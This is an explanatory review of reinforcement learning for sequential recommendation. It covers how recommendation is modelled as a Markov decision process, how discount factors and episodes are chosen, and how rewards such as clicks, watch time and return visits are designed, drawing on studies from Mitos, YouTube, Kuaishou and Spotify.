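# Reinforcement learning for sequential recommendation: optimising cumulative engagement and learning from historical user logs

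## Recommenders, user logs and reinforcement learning

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a user from a catalogue too large to browse. The items may be videos, books, news stories or products. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Heckerman and Brafman, 2005) describes how these systems spread in the 1990s, when website operators realised that visitors could not find what interested them among everything on offer. Some recommenders match item descriptions, so a reader of Thai cookbooks gets other books on Asian food. Others use collaborative filtering, which ignores what the items are about and recommends what users with similar histories went on to choose.

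Most recommenders predict which item the user is most likely to click, watch or buy next, and show that item. Reinforcement learning instead aims to choose a series of recommendations that maximises a total, such as purchases or return visits. Experimenting on real users costs money and can erode their goodwill, so most reinforcement learning recommenders learn from records of what an earlier recommender showed and how people responded.

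### From a billion items to one screen

A large platform cannot run its best model on every item each time somebody opens the app. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has to answer each in under half a second, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Large recommenders therefore work in stages, starting with models that need little compute and ending with those that need the most.

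The first stage is candidate generation, or retrieval. On YouTube, it cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. A common technique represents every user and item as a list of numbers and fetches the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes this stage as favouring recall over precision, meaning it should include the good items even if some poor ones get in too. Later stages can remove poor items but cannot recover good ones that retrieval missed.

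In the next stage, ranking, a slower and more accurate model scores each surviving candidate, typically on the predicted chance of a click or the predicted time the user will spend, as *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes. The top ten or so go on to re-ranking, which accounts for what the scores leave out by removing items the user has explicitly disliked, lifting newer material, mixing topics and making room for items that earn the company money. The user sees the result as a page or feed, and researchers call the set of items shown together a slate.

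Most research tunes each stage separately, according to *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025). At Kuaishou, hundreds of objectives belonging to users, video makers and the platform enter at various points in the chain. A reinforcement learning method in the ranking stage can choose only among the candidates that retrieval passed on. The historical data come from the whole chain, so the logging policy, meaning the earlier recommender or mixture of recommenders whose choices produced the data, is usually a stack of models and hand-written rules that nobody wrote down as a single rule.

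### What a log contains

Users can give explicit feedback, such as a star rating, or implicit feedback through their behaviour, such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Early systems asked for ratings. Later ones, as Shani and colleagues describe, mostly assumed that people like what they buy, and scored purchased items 1 and all others 0. One group of researchers tried to improve on this crude scheme with a special browser that tracked reading time, scrolling and mouse movements, but found no scoring method that did consistently better.

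Implicit feedback is plentiful because users produce it without being asked, but it is hard to interpret, especially when a user takes no action. Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2015), in *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks*, reason that a user who has not clicked on an item probably did not know it existed. Dislike is less likely, but it becomes more plausible the more popular the item is, since more people will have seen it and passed it over.

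For each video in a user's recent history, Kuaishou's system takes in the identifiers of the video and its author, the video's tags and length, when and for how long the user watched it, and whether the user liked it, forwarded it, commented, disliked it, followed the author or opened the author's profile. The Israeli online bookshop Mitos, where Shani and colleagues ran their system, kept simpler records, but they were more useful in one respect because they included each list of recommendations the site displayed and whether the customer bought anything on it.

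The Mitos log records what the system offered as well as what the person did in response, whereas many logs record only the person's actions. One of the two datasets that Hidasi and colleagues used came from a video site where several algorithms recommended what to watch next beside every video. They note that these recommendations influenced users. The viewing histories therefore partly reflect those algorithms. Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias, because feedback exists only for items that the earlier system showed.

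### Learning to predict the next item

Sequential recommenders take the order of events into account. Shani and colleagues saw why order matters in the bookshop's sales. Customers who bought novels by Roger Zelazny, a science-fiction author who used mythological themes, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu mythology, but buyers of mythology books did not appear to go on to buy his novels.

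Hidasi and colleagues built GRU4Rec for sites that cannot identify visitors and have only the clicks from the current visit. It is a recurrent neural network that summarises the session as a list of numbers. After each click, it updates this list and scores items by how likely they are to be clicked next. Training compares the score of the item the visitor clicked next with the scores of some other items, and adjusts the network so that the clicked item scores higher. The larger of the two training sets covered about six months on a shopping site, with nearly 8 million sessions and 31.6 million clicks on 37,483 products. To test the model, the researchers played back later sessions one event at a time and counted how often the true next item was among the model's top 20.

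*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) keeps the same task but uses a different network, SASRec, which replaces the running summary with self-attention. This mechanism, borrowed from machine translation, weighs each earlier item directly by its relevance to the next prediction. If a user watched videos A, B, C and D in that order, the model receives A, B, C and is trained to produce B, C, D. The design blocks it from looking ahead, so it must predict B from A alone, C from A and B, and D from all three.

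This is next-item prediction. It is appealing because user logs supply both the training examples and the correct answers, so nobody has to label data or run an experiment. The task is still standard. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) defines recommendation as ranking items by how likely each is to be the user's next interaction, and uses SASRec, an eight-year-old model, to supply the candidates.

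The item a user is most likely to choose next is not always the best one to recommend. Shani and colleagues give the example of an electronics shop that can recommend a video recorder, with a 60% chance of a sale, or a video camera, with a 50% chance. A system that recommends the most likely purchase would pick the recorder, but the shop may do better with the camera because camera owners come back for accessories. The most likely purchase may also be one the customer would have made anyway, in which case recommending it takes up a place on the screen without changing what they buy.

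### Reinforcement learning in plain terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time. A recommender trained this way has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of recommending each item in a given state. The state is the information the system has about the user at that moment, usually a summary of past interactions. After each recommendation, the system receives a reward, a number credited to that one choice, such as 1 for a click or 5 for a purchase. Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from that moment onward.

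Rewards further in the future usually count for less, because a discount factor between 0 and 1 scales them down at each step. At 0, only the immediate response counts, so the policy recommends the recorder over the camera. As the factor approaches 1, the accessories bought months later count almost in full. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applies the field's vocabulary to this case, with the recommender as the agent and the user it acts on as the environment.

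In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) name trial and error and delayed reward as the two features that distinguish reinforcement learning from other machine learning. Delayed reward makes the problem hard. If a user watches forty videos on Monday and returns on Thursday, it is unclear which of the videos, if any, led the user to come back.

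Reinforcement learning usually relies on trial and error, which is awkward for a business. In the textbook setting, the policy gathers its own data by trying an item, observing the response and adjusting its probabilities. If it wrongly predicts that some users would love opera, it corrects the error after they skip opera a few times. Offline reinforcement learning removes this correction because the policy learns from a fixed log, with no new interaction during training. The log only records responses to items that the earlier system showed. If that system never showed opera to teenagers, the log has no evidence of whether they like it, so the data can't correct a new policy's wrong prediction.

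Practice often falls between these extremes. At Mitos, the deployed system collected responses to its own recommendations while its policy stayed fixed, and every two or three weeks the site's administrator ran a process that updated the model from those responses.

### Experiments on users

Before it has learned anything, a policy recommends at random. "No commercial site will deploy a system with such behavior", Shani and colleagues wrote. They therefore fitted a predictive model to purchases made before the shop had any recommender, then used its forecasts to initialise the policy. They also limited experimentation after launch. Of the three books displayed, the first was always the one the model valued most, while the second and third were chosen partly at random, with higher-valued books more likely to appear.

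Platforms do allow finished systems to be compared in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users receive the new system while the others keep the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large for chance to explain must come from the system. At Mitos, the last bit of a randomly generated shopping-cart number decided whether a customer got recommendations from the reinforcement learning policy or from the predictive model. Average profit per session was 28% higher with the policy, excluding the first purchase of each session, because the shopping-cart recommendations appeared only after a customer had put a book in the cart. When the researchers reshuffled the data at random, 8% of the reshufflings gave a gap at least that large, so the result is encouraging but misses the usual 5% standard.

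The researchers also wanted to measure the value of having recommendations at all. The shop's owner refused to withhold them from a random group of customers, because people would have had different experiences of the same site, but agreed to switch them off for everyone for a week. Profit per session that week was 17% lower than in the following week, when recommendations were on. This was not an A/B test, and the researchers concede that the season or a special event could explain part of the difference.

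Two decades later, Kuaishou tested its OneRec system for one week on 5% of the traffic in two feeds with 400 million daily users, where a change of 0.1% in the time people spend in the app counts as statistically significant. The best-performing version raised that time by 0.54% in one feed and 1.24% in the other. Chance is a minor worry with samples this large, but OneRec differed from the old system in nearly every respect, so the gains cannot be credited to reinforcement learning in particular. A week is also a short time for measuring long-term effects.

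### A short history

In 2001 Bohnenberger and Jameson treated guiding shoppers around an airport as a sequential decision problem, using a hand-written model and students in place of customers. Shani and colleagues published a first version of their bookshop system in 2002 and the live results in 2005. Bandit methods, also popular for recommendation, are simpler. They too learn by trial and error, but they assume that a recommendation does not alter the user's later state, as Afsar, Crump and Far explain in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, a survey of work up to September 2021. Full reinforcement learning remained rare because the older algorithms could not handle very large catalogues. Deep reinforcement learning removed much of that obstacle by using neural networks to generalise from situations in the data to new ones. Lin and colleagues found only a few papers between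 2005 and 2017 and a clear rise from 2018, and in these years researchers at Google applied the approach to YouTube. The generative recommenders of 2025 and 2026, such as OneRec, produce the identifiers of recommended items token by token, as a language model produces text, and some add reinforcement learning to that training.

Two questions have remained open throughout. The first is whether optimising for the long run beats a good next-item predictor by enough to matter. The bookshop evidence was mixed from the start. Alongside the 28% result from the live test, the same researchers ran a simulation in which the best long-run policy earned an average of 118.5 shekels and recommending the likeliest purchase earned 117.0, a gap of little more than 1%. The second question is how learning from old logs affects a policy, since those logs record only the responses to what an earlier recommender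 showed.

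## How recommendation is written as a sequential decision problem

To train a recommender to maximise total engagement over time instead of the next click, its designers must specify what the system can observe, what it can choose and how users may respond. They usually do this with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each one can affect the next. Shani and colleagues modelled recommendation at a bookshop as an MDP in 2002. Later recommenders still use MDPs but define almost all of the components differently.

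### The parts of the model

In a feed that shows one video at a time, for example, each recommendation is one step of the process, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The process has five parts.

- The state sₜ might hold the last fifty videos before step t and how long the user watched each.
- The action aₜ is the video the system recommends, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing video a in state s.
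- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that recommending a in state s leads to state s′. Watching, skipping and closing the app all enter the model here.
- The reward rₜ is the minutes watched, and r(s, a) is its average for video a in state s.
- The discount factor γ applies once per recommendation, however much time passes between one and the next.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Anything in a user's past that still affects their behaviour therefore has to be in the state.

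In the bookshop, the state was usually the customer's last three purchases. When the customer bought another book, it replaced the oldest of the three. Customers could buy a book whether or not the shop had recommended it, so the transition probabilities had to reflect how much a recommendation changes behaviour. Shani and colleagues had only pre-launch sales to learn from, so they assumed that recommending a book multiplies its chance of being the next purchase by a constant above 1 and lowers the chances of all the others. Many later systems avoid such assumptions by using algorithms that Lin and colleagues call model-free, which learn from recorded steps without modelling the transition probabilities.

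The return from step t onward is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

and the objective is to find the policy with the highest average return from the start:

maximise over π: J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E stands for an average over users' starting states, the policy's random choices and the users' responses. The policy affects this average by picking the items and, through the transitions, by changing which states users end up in.

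Two further quantities, the value functions, do most of the work in the algorithms:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

V(s) is the average return from state s onward when the system follows π. Q(s, a) is the same average when the system recommends a first and follows π after that. A version of the Bellman equation connects them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, a recommendation is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leaves the user. If a system had the correct Q for the best possible policy, it would not need to plan at all. It could just recommend the item with the highest Q each time.

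### How far ahead the discount factor looks

Suppose the feed has two types of item. The user watches a type A item for 10 minutes, after which the session continues with probability 0.5. The user watches a type B item for 6 minutes, but the session then continues with probability 0.9. Nothing else about the user changes. If the feed always shows one type, with reward r and continuation probability p, then V = r + γpV, so V = r / (1 − γp).

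| γ | Always A (minutes) | Always B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| 2/3 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 18.2 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 |

Without discounting, B earns three times as much as A. B still earns much more at γ = 0.9, but A earns more when γ is below 2/3. Mixing the types does not help at γ = 0.9, because the four extra minutes from showing A first do not make up for the greater risk that the user leaves. Showing A once and B from then on is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 31.6 = 24.2 minutes, compared with 31.6 for showing B from the start.

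The users are the same in every row of the table, so only the discount factor, which the designers choose, determines whether the system gives later rewards enough weight to prefer B. A common rule of thumb is that a system with discount factor γ takes into account rewards up to about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) calls this the effective horizon. It is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

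B wins at high γ only because the two types differ in how often users stay. *SOBA* (2020), a model of video sessions, instead assumes that users leave with the same probability after every request, whatever the system recommends. Under that assumption, A would win at every discount factor up to and including 1, because looking ahead helps only if recommendations change what happens next.

As the horizon lengthens, the system's preferred option can change and then change back. In one of Samiei and colleagues' toy problems, the left path gives an immediate reward of 10, while the right path gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. The right path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when the discount factor γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. In that range, γ is high enough for the 50 to outweigh the immediate 10, but low enough that the later loss doesn't cancel the advantage.

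The best discount factor γ also depends on the data, because rewards far in the future are harder to predict. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that results improved as γ rose from 0 and then worsened, and recommends values below the 0.95 or 0.99 common in game-playing systems. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) tried values from 0.5 to 0.999 and settled on 0.99. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2020 experiment measured how highly each model ranked the item the user actually chose next, and choosing items for their long-term effect does little to raise that score. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) uses a separate discount factor for each kind of response, such as watch time or likes.

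### What the state holds and where an episode ends

Shani and colleagues left age and gender out of the state and kept at most five past purchases. Even so, the vast majority of possible three-book states never occurred in their data. A richer state captures more of what matters about a user, but fewer users share it exactly, so modern systems rely on neural networks. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that uses a recurrent network, as GRU4Rec does, and feeds it the page, device and time along with each video.

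Designers must also choose the length of an episode, the period over which they add up rewards. The natural choice is one session. In *RecoMind* (2025), a session starts when the user begins engaging and ends when they exit. The opening state includes the latest recommendations from before the session and the user's responses to them. The policy can therefore use information from earlier sessions to choose items, but its total reward doesn't include what the user does in later sessions.

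To bring Kuaishou users back sooner, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a user's sessions as one process with no end and minimises the total time between them. It applies no discount between requests in the same session and a factor of 0.95 from one session to the next. If every request were discounted by 0.95, a session of fifty requests would reduce the weight of everything after it to about 8%. In a simulator fitted to logs, users returned after 2.001 days on average with a basic version of the method that optimised only the time to the next visit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 between sessions, the same version reduced the average to 1.961 days, an improvement of 2%.

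Leaving a page is also different from leaving the platform. A YouTube user who ignores every suggestion beside a video may go to the home page and watch something there. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, point out that earlier methods typically gave an abandoned page a future value of zero, which overstates the value of every click. They estimate how much value comes after a user abandons a page, and credit a click only with what it adds beyond that. If a user would have watched 20 more minutes after abandoning the page and a click leads to 25, they credit the click with 5 minutes.

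Some activity does not come from the recommender, as when a listener searches for a particular song. Matveev, Makeev and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, studied logs from a music service that mark which plays came from recommendations. Their state includes the plays that listeners started themselves, because these reveal taste, but they do not treat those plays as actions. An episode is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. This avoids crediting the policy for choices it did not make, but it can also leave out plays that the policy led to. If a recommended song leads the listener to search for the singer's other work, the episode ends and none of those plays count. The bookshop model instead counted the profit from every purchase, recommended or not.

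### What counts as an action

In the simplest version, each action is one item. Most screens show several items, so *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) makes the action a whole slate and adds a "null item" to represent the user choosing nothing. In Wu and colleagues' version, the action is an ordering of the candidates returned by the retrieval stage.

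An ordered slate of ten items from a catalogue of a million allows about 10⁶⁰ possible actions. Using retrieval to narrow the catalogue to 500 candidates still leaves about 9 × 10²⁶. Ie and colleagues describe three resulting problems: no system could try every slate even once in a given state, it is hard to generalise from one slate to another, and the system has to find the best slate within tens of milliseconds. Their solution, SlateQ, calculates a slate's value from the values of the individual items on it.

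In other designs, the action is smaller than a slate. In Cai and colleagues' system, eight existing models predict a user's responses to each video, such as watch time, likes and follows. The action is a set of eight numbers between 0 and 4, used as weights to combine the predictions into one score per video, and the system shows the user the six videos with the highest scores. The policy never handles individual videos, so the size of the catalogue does not affect it, but it can favour a video only for qualities that the eight models predict. *PrefRec* (2022) handles a large catalogue differently. Its policy produces a list of numbers in the same format as the system's item representations, and the system recommends the item that matches it best.

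### Where the model fits badly

A video platform doesn't have the fixed set of actions and fixed transition probabilities of a textbook MDP. Chen and colleagues describe a YouTube catalogue of many millions of videos that keeps growing, with the least feedback on the newest videos, and users whose interests keep shifting. A value learned last month may therefore be out of date.

More fundamentally, the system cannot observe the user's mind. The same five cooking videos may play to the end for two users, one planning a dinner and the other asleep. Their logged states are identical, but they will respond differently to a sixth video, so the logged state omits information that affects what happens next.

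The formal remedy is a partially observable MDP, in which the true state is hidden and the system has to infer it from observations. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* (2016) argues for this approach because users typically view less than 1% of the items, which is far too little to reveal their interests in full. Most systems instead use a summary of the user's history as the state, which Ie and colleagues describe as a way to capture some aspects of the hidden state. The resulting Q-values are averages over everyone with a similar summary, including people who want quite different things.

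### When looking one step ahead is enough

Contextual bandits, which take the user's situation into account, avoid many of these difficulties by ignoring future rewards. In MDP terms, every episode lasts one step, or equivalently γ = 0, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a). LinUCB, reviewed in *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026), predicts each item's reward with a linear formula and adds a bonus for items whose reward is uncertain, which encourages trying them.

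In the two-item feed, a bandit would always show A and lose most of the watch time. However, it needs no data about later outcomes, and attributing each reward to a recommendation is straightforward.

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that sets two of the weights in the home feed's ranking formula for each request. One weight rewards posts that the user is likely to save, and the other rewards posts likely to lead the user on to related ones. Each weight can take seven values, which gives 49 possible actions, few enough to try all of them at random on a small share of live traffic. In a live test, the system raised saves by 0.12% and sessions with at least one key positive action by 0.11%. Fixed weights set to the same averages lowered saves by 0.24% and raised those sessions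 by 0.02%. The gain therefore seems to come from adapting the weights to each request, without any planning.

Zhou and colleagues justify γ = 0 by saying that the weights affect only the current request. That can't be strictly true, since what people see today may affect whether they return tomorrow. They acknowledge that the method ignores retention and say it is best suited to goals with quick feedback. They also warn that outside influences and changes over time distort the results more when the horizon is longer.

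Researchers can check whether planning could help before they try it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did this in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2022), using four public film-rating datasets on which others had tested reinforcement learning recommenders. A greedy model, which always picked the film with the highest predicted rating, earned the highest reward on three of the four datasets and came within 0.2% of the best on the fourth. The reinforcement learning models did worse as the discount factor γ rose.

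The researchers then compared greedy choices with a search that tracked the ten most promising sequences of films over forty recommendations. In a simulator fitted to the ratings, the greedy choices achieved between 98.4% and 99.8% of the search's reward. The search can miss the best sequence, so the true gap may be larger, but there was evidently little to gain from planning ahead.

This is strong evidence against using these datasets to demonstrate the benefits of long-term methods. It is much weaker evidence about live feeds, because the ratings include no return visits and every simulated user stayed for all forty recommendations. Recommending an item like B could therefore never earn extra reward by making users stay longer or come back.

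### Planning one session and estimating the rest

Between one step and an endless future there is a middle course. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, start by splitting a shop's monthly result into three factors:

reward per month = reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month

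A bandit improves only the first factor. Reinforcement learning with sessions as episodes can improve the first two, but it treats the number of sessions as fixed. In the researchers' example, such a policy recommends exactly what each customer came for and makes a sale in every session. Customers never find out what else the shop stocks, so they come back less often and the monthly total falls. Treating the whole month as one episode would fix this in principle, but the data needed grows with the length of the episode.

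Their algorithm, Short Horizon Policy Improvement, plans over k steps, roughly one session, and then adds a bonus for the state in which the session leaves the user. It scores a recommendation by the average of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏVᵦ(sₜ₊ₖ) − Vᵦ(sₜ)

Here Vᵦ is the value function of the logging policy β, which the researchers estimate from the logs. The last term subtracts what the old recommender would have earned from the same starting point, so a positive score means an improvement. Without the Vᵦ terms, the formula reduces to ordinary session-based reinforcement learning. If k = 1 as well, it reduces to a bandit.

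If the bonus were the value function of the best possible policy, even a method that looked only one step ahead would choose perfectly, because the bonus would already account for future rewards. The logs can supply only the value of continuing with the old recommender, which is a useful guide as long as the states that were promising under the old system are also promising under the new one.

The test results are encouraging, but all the users were simulated and had fixed preferences. In RecoGym, a simulated shop to which Mazoure and colleagues added a long-term reward, the method scored 0.33, compared with 0.08 for a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm and −0.02 for a bandit. Another one-step method scored 0.25, but results varied enough between runs that its gap from 0.33 could be chance. The researchers also fitted a simulator to 120,000 interactions from a live service,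 with a reward that reflected whether users would resubscribe. There, their method scored −0.29 and was the only one to beat the logging policy, which scored −0.69. The standard offline algorithm scored −1.02 and the bandit −1.53. The researchers left live deployment and users with changing tastes to future work.

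## Choosing the reward: clicks, purchases, watch time and return visits

Reinforcement learning trains a recommender to maximise reward, so choosing the reward means deciding what counts as a good recommendation. Designers can base the reward only on signals they can measure. Most of the signals that arrive quickly and in large numbers are poor predictors of long-term value, and those that reflect it better are rarer and take longer to arrive.

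### What the signals measure

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How common it is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Interest in a title or picture | Within seconds | Very common | It favours titles that promise more than the item delivers |
| Watch or listening time | How long the item played | By the end of the item | Available for every item played | Long items collect more minutes, and an item may play to an empty room |
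| Like or save | A deliberate reaction | Usually within minutes | Uncommon | Many people who enjoy an item never press the button |
| Purchase | Willingness to pay | Minutes to days | Rare | The customer might have bought the item anyway |
| Return visit | Continued use of the service | Hours to months | One for many recommendations | Habit and notifications also bring people back |

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* how an item with an eye-catching title and poor content can win positive feedback at first but later weaken users' loyalty to the platform. It is harder to win purchases this way, but there are few purchases to learn from. One public shopping log that researchers use for testing holds about 1.1 million clicks and 44,000 purchases, or about 25 clicks per purchase.

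The same behaviour can also mean different things on different services. Yandex Music listeners often want to return to a familiar track, so the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) treats repetition as a signal to learn from and describes this as a difference from short video and online shopping.

### Putting the signals on one scale

To train on several signals at once, designers usually give each one a fixed weight and add them up. On public shopping logs, researchers have given a click a reward of 1 and a purchase a reward of 5. In their music study, Matveev and colleagues give each recommended track 1 for a like plus one tenth of the fraction played, with no penalty for a skip, so the reward runs from 0 to 1.1. Ten tracks played to the end but not liked therefore earn as much as one track that the listener likes and immediately skips.

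The YouTube system that Chen and colleagues described in 2019 combines several user activities into its immediate reward and gives zero to recommended videos that the user doesn't click. It then adds up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation can get credit for the rest of an evening's viewing but not for a visit the following evening.

No amount of logged data can determine the weights in such formulas. Suppose a shop can recommend a novelty lamp, which 40% of customers click and 2% buy, or a desk lamp, which 20% click and 6% buy. If a click earns a reward of 1 and a purchase earns w, the expected reward is 0.40 + 0.02w for the novelty lamp and 0.20 + 0.06w for the desk lamp. The two tie at w = 5, so the shop should recommend the novelty lamp at w = 4 and the desk lamp at w = 6. The shop can estimate all four percentages from its log, but it has to choose w itself. A shop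 can use profit instead, as the Mitos bookshop did, but likes on a music service have no price.

Testing different reward weights can find the one that works best for the algorithm, but that weight may not reflect what a purchase is worth. In experiments on the shopping logs, raising the purchase reward above the click reward improved purchase predictions at first. Raising it further made them worse, possibly because large gaps between rewards destabilised training.

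Liu and colleagues let the weights differ from user to user. Their model, DT4IER, uses a user's features to produce two weights that sum to 1, one for the click rate and one for how often the user returns. Training favours weights that make the weighted total large, but penalises any gap between the two weighted rewards. For a user whose remaining click reward is 4 and whose remaining return reward is 1, a strong penalty pushes the weights towards 0.2 and 0.8, at which both weighted rewards equal 0.8. Designers don't have to pick the weights by hand, but they are still choosing to favour equal contributions, and the result changes if they measure return frequency per month instead of per week.

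### One return visit, hundreds of possible causes

Delayed reward is a particular problem for return visits, because a user may watch 300 recommended videos in the week before one. Crediting all 300 with the return would mostly reward videos that made no difference. Mazoure and colleagues point out that the user's other interactions with the system also confound the signal.

In principle, comparing the Q-values of two items in the same state deals with this, because the effects of the other 299 videos cancel out over enough users, but this requires a great many users. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, an account of podcast recommendation at Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) liken the task to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects somebody's lifetime health.

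The researchers measured the problem using data from a live test of two policies that led to very different amounts of long-term listening. Each user had received one podcast recommendation from one of the policies, and the researchers compared how many minutes the two groups spent on all podcasts over the next 60 days. Even with a sample of 2.56 million, they could not tell the policies apart, because ordinary variation in people's listening hid the effect of one recommendation.

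Even with unlimited data, how much credit a recommendation deserves depends on the rest of the system. A listener may discover a podcast on the search page and keep up with it because the home page later suggests new episodes. The discovery might have been worth little without those suggestions. At Spotify, separate teams run these parts of the app, and each normally optimises for its own immediate results.

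Cai and colleagues include the time between visits in the reward anyway, using an algorithm described in a later section. The methods below instead use a signal that arrives sooner or varies less than a return visit.

### Following one podcast at a time

Spotify's solution rests on the idea that recommendations matter in the long run mainly by starting habits with particular shows. If so, the system can ignore the rest of a person's listening and ask only how recommending a show changes their future listening to that show. Maystre and colleagues value a recommendation as

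[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not recommended)] × [1 + V(after listening) − V(after not listening)]

where P is the probability of listening today and V is the number of later days on which the user should return to the show. The 1 counts today's listen. The subtractions prevent the system from taking credit for listening that would have happened anyway, which matters most for shows that people already follow.

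For an unfamiliar show, both subtracted terms are close to zero, because a person is unlikely to stumble on that particular show today without help. Spotify checked this by choosing promotions for some users and never displaying them. Those users were about ten times less likely to discover the chosen show. The formula then shrinks to

score = P(listen) × (1 + expected return days over the next 60 days)

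A show that 10% of people would try, and then return to on one more day, scores 0.2. A show that only 5% would try, but would return to on nine more days, scores 0.5. A system that maximises immediate listening would choose the first show.

Spotify already had a model for the probability of listening. To predict return days, the researchers represented each show as a list of numbers, fitted to the behaviour of people who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier, and combined it with an existing list describing the user's tastes. They used discoveries from across the app, including search, which gave them far more data than the promotions alone. When they re-examined the comparison that had failed with 2.56 million recommendations, this approach had a standard error more than 350 times smaller. Because the data needed grows with the square of the standard error, it needed about 120,000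 times less data. This reduction holds only if recommendations affect return days by getting people to listen to the recommended show, and not in other ways.

The first A/B test gave each user a single recommendation on a home-screen banner during one week in twelve markets, each with 3 to 74 eligible shows. For 37% of users, all the tested policies would have picked the same show. Among the rest, the new score led to fewer first listens than the old one, but people spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days and listened to it on 32% more days.

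Those figures could overstate the benefit if the new show replaced other listening. A second test therefore measured podcast listening throughout the app. For nine weeks, it changed the order of a whole row of podcast recommendations, with tens of thousands of shows eligible. In the eighth week, total podcast minutes were 1.7% higher than in the control group. Over the first six weeks, minutes spent on newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2%, and the number of users who made at least one lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. The 1.7% is the better measure of what Spotify gained, though it leaves out any music that the podcasts displaced. It is a large effect for a change to one row. Because it took weeks to build up, a short test would have missed much of it.

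### Early signs of a return

Podcasts suit this method because people come back to the same show. A user of a short-video feed may never watch the same video twice, so the designers need another early sign of a lasting effect. Medical researchers call such a sign a surrogate. For example, they may measure blood pressure when it would take too long to see whether patients have heart attacks.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for behaviour that could serve as a surrogate for long-term user experience on a Google platform with billions of users. They followed 2 million infrequent visitors for five months, and only 2.3% became frequent visitors. In a longer sample, this change took a median of 14 weeks. They then tested whether behaviour in the first four weeks could predict who would become a frequent visitor, including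 how many topics people watched, how often they repeated or finished items, and how soon they returned to particular pages.

The model ranked a user who became frequent above one who did not 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among users who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, the figure fell to between 57% and 63%, because much of the model's apparent predictive power came from how active users already were. The two most consistent predictors were the variety of topics in a user's history and the time between visits to the home page.

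To turn variety into a reward, the researchers used entropy, D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the user's last two weeks of viewing that went to topic i. D is zero if everything is on one topic and grows as viewing spreads out. They multiplied the original reward by

exp[5 × (D after this item − D before it)]

If each video has one topic and a user has watched nine cooking videos, a travel video raises D from 0 to about 0.33 and earns about five times its normal reward. If the user then returns to cooking, D falls slightly and the next video earns about 0.9 times its normal reward. An item the user ignores still earns nothing, so the policy is rewarded only for variety that people accept. The second surrogate multiplied an item's reward by 11 if the user soon returned to the home page and found something there to watch properly.

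A surrogate can predict the outcome without causing it. People may explore more topics because they are already growing fond of a platform, in which case recommending more variety would not bring them back more often. Wang and colleagues therefore tried both rewards in live tests on a reinforcement learning recommender, which provide much stronger evidence than the predictions. Rewarding variety significantly raised a measure of visiting frequency, and the gain grew during the test. Rewarding home-page returns also increased visits, mainly among infrequent users.

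Work outside recommendation explains why a stand-in can work better than the outcome it replaces. In a marketing study, *Doing More with Less*, choosing which customers to target from short-term signals gave better long-run results than using the long-term outcome itself, because the short-term signals vary much less, even though they miss part of that outcome. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* supports the approach with two experiments on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, each with more than a million users, in which short-term measurements helped predict long-term effects more accurately than existing methods could.

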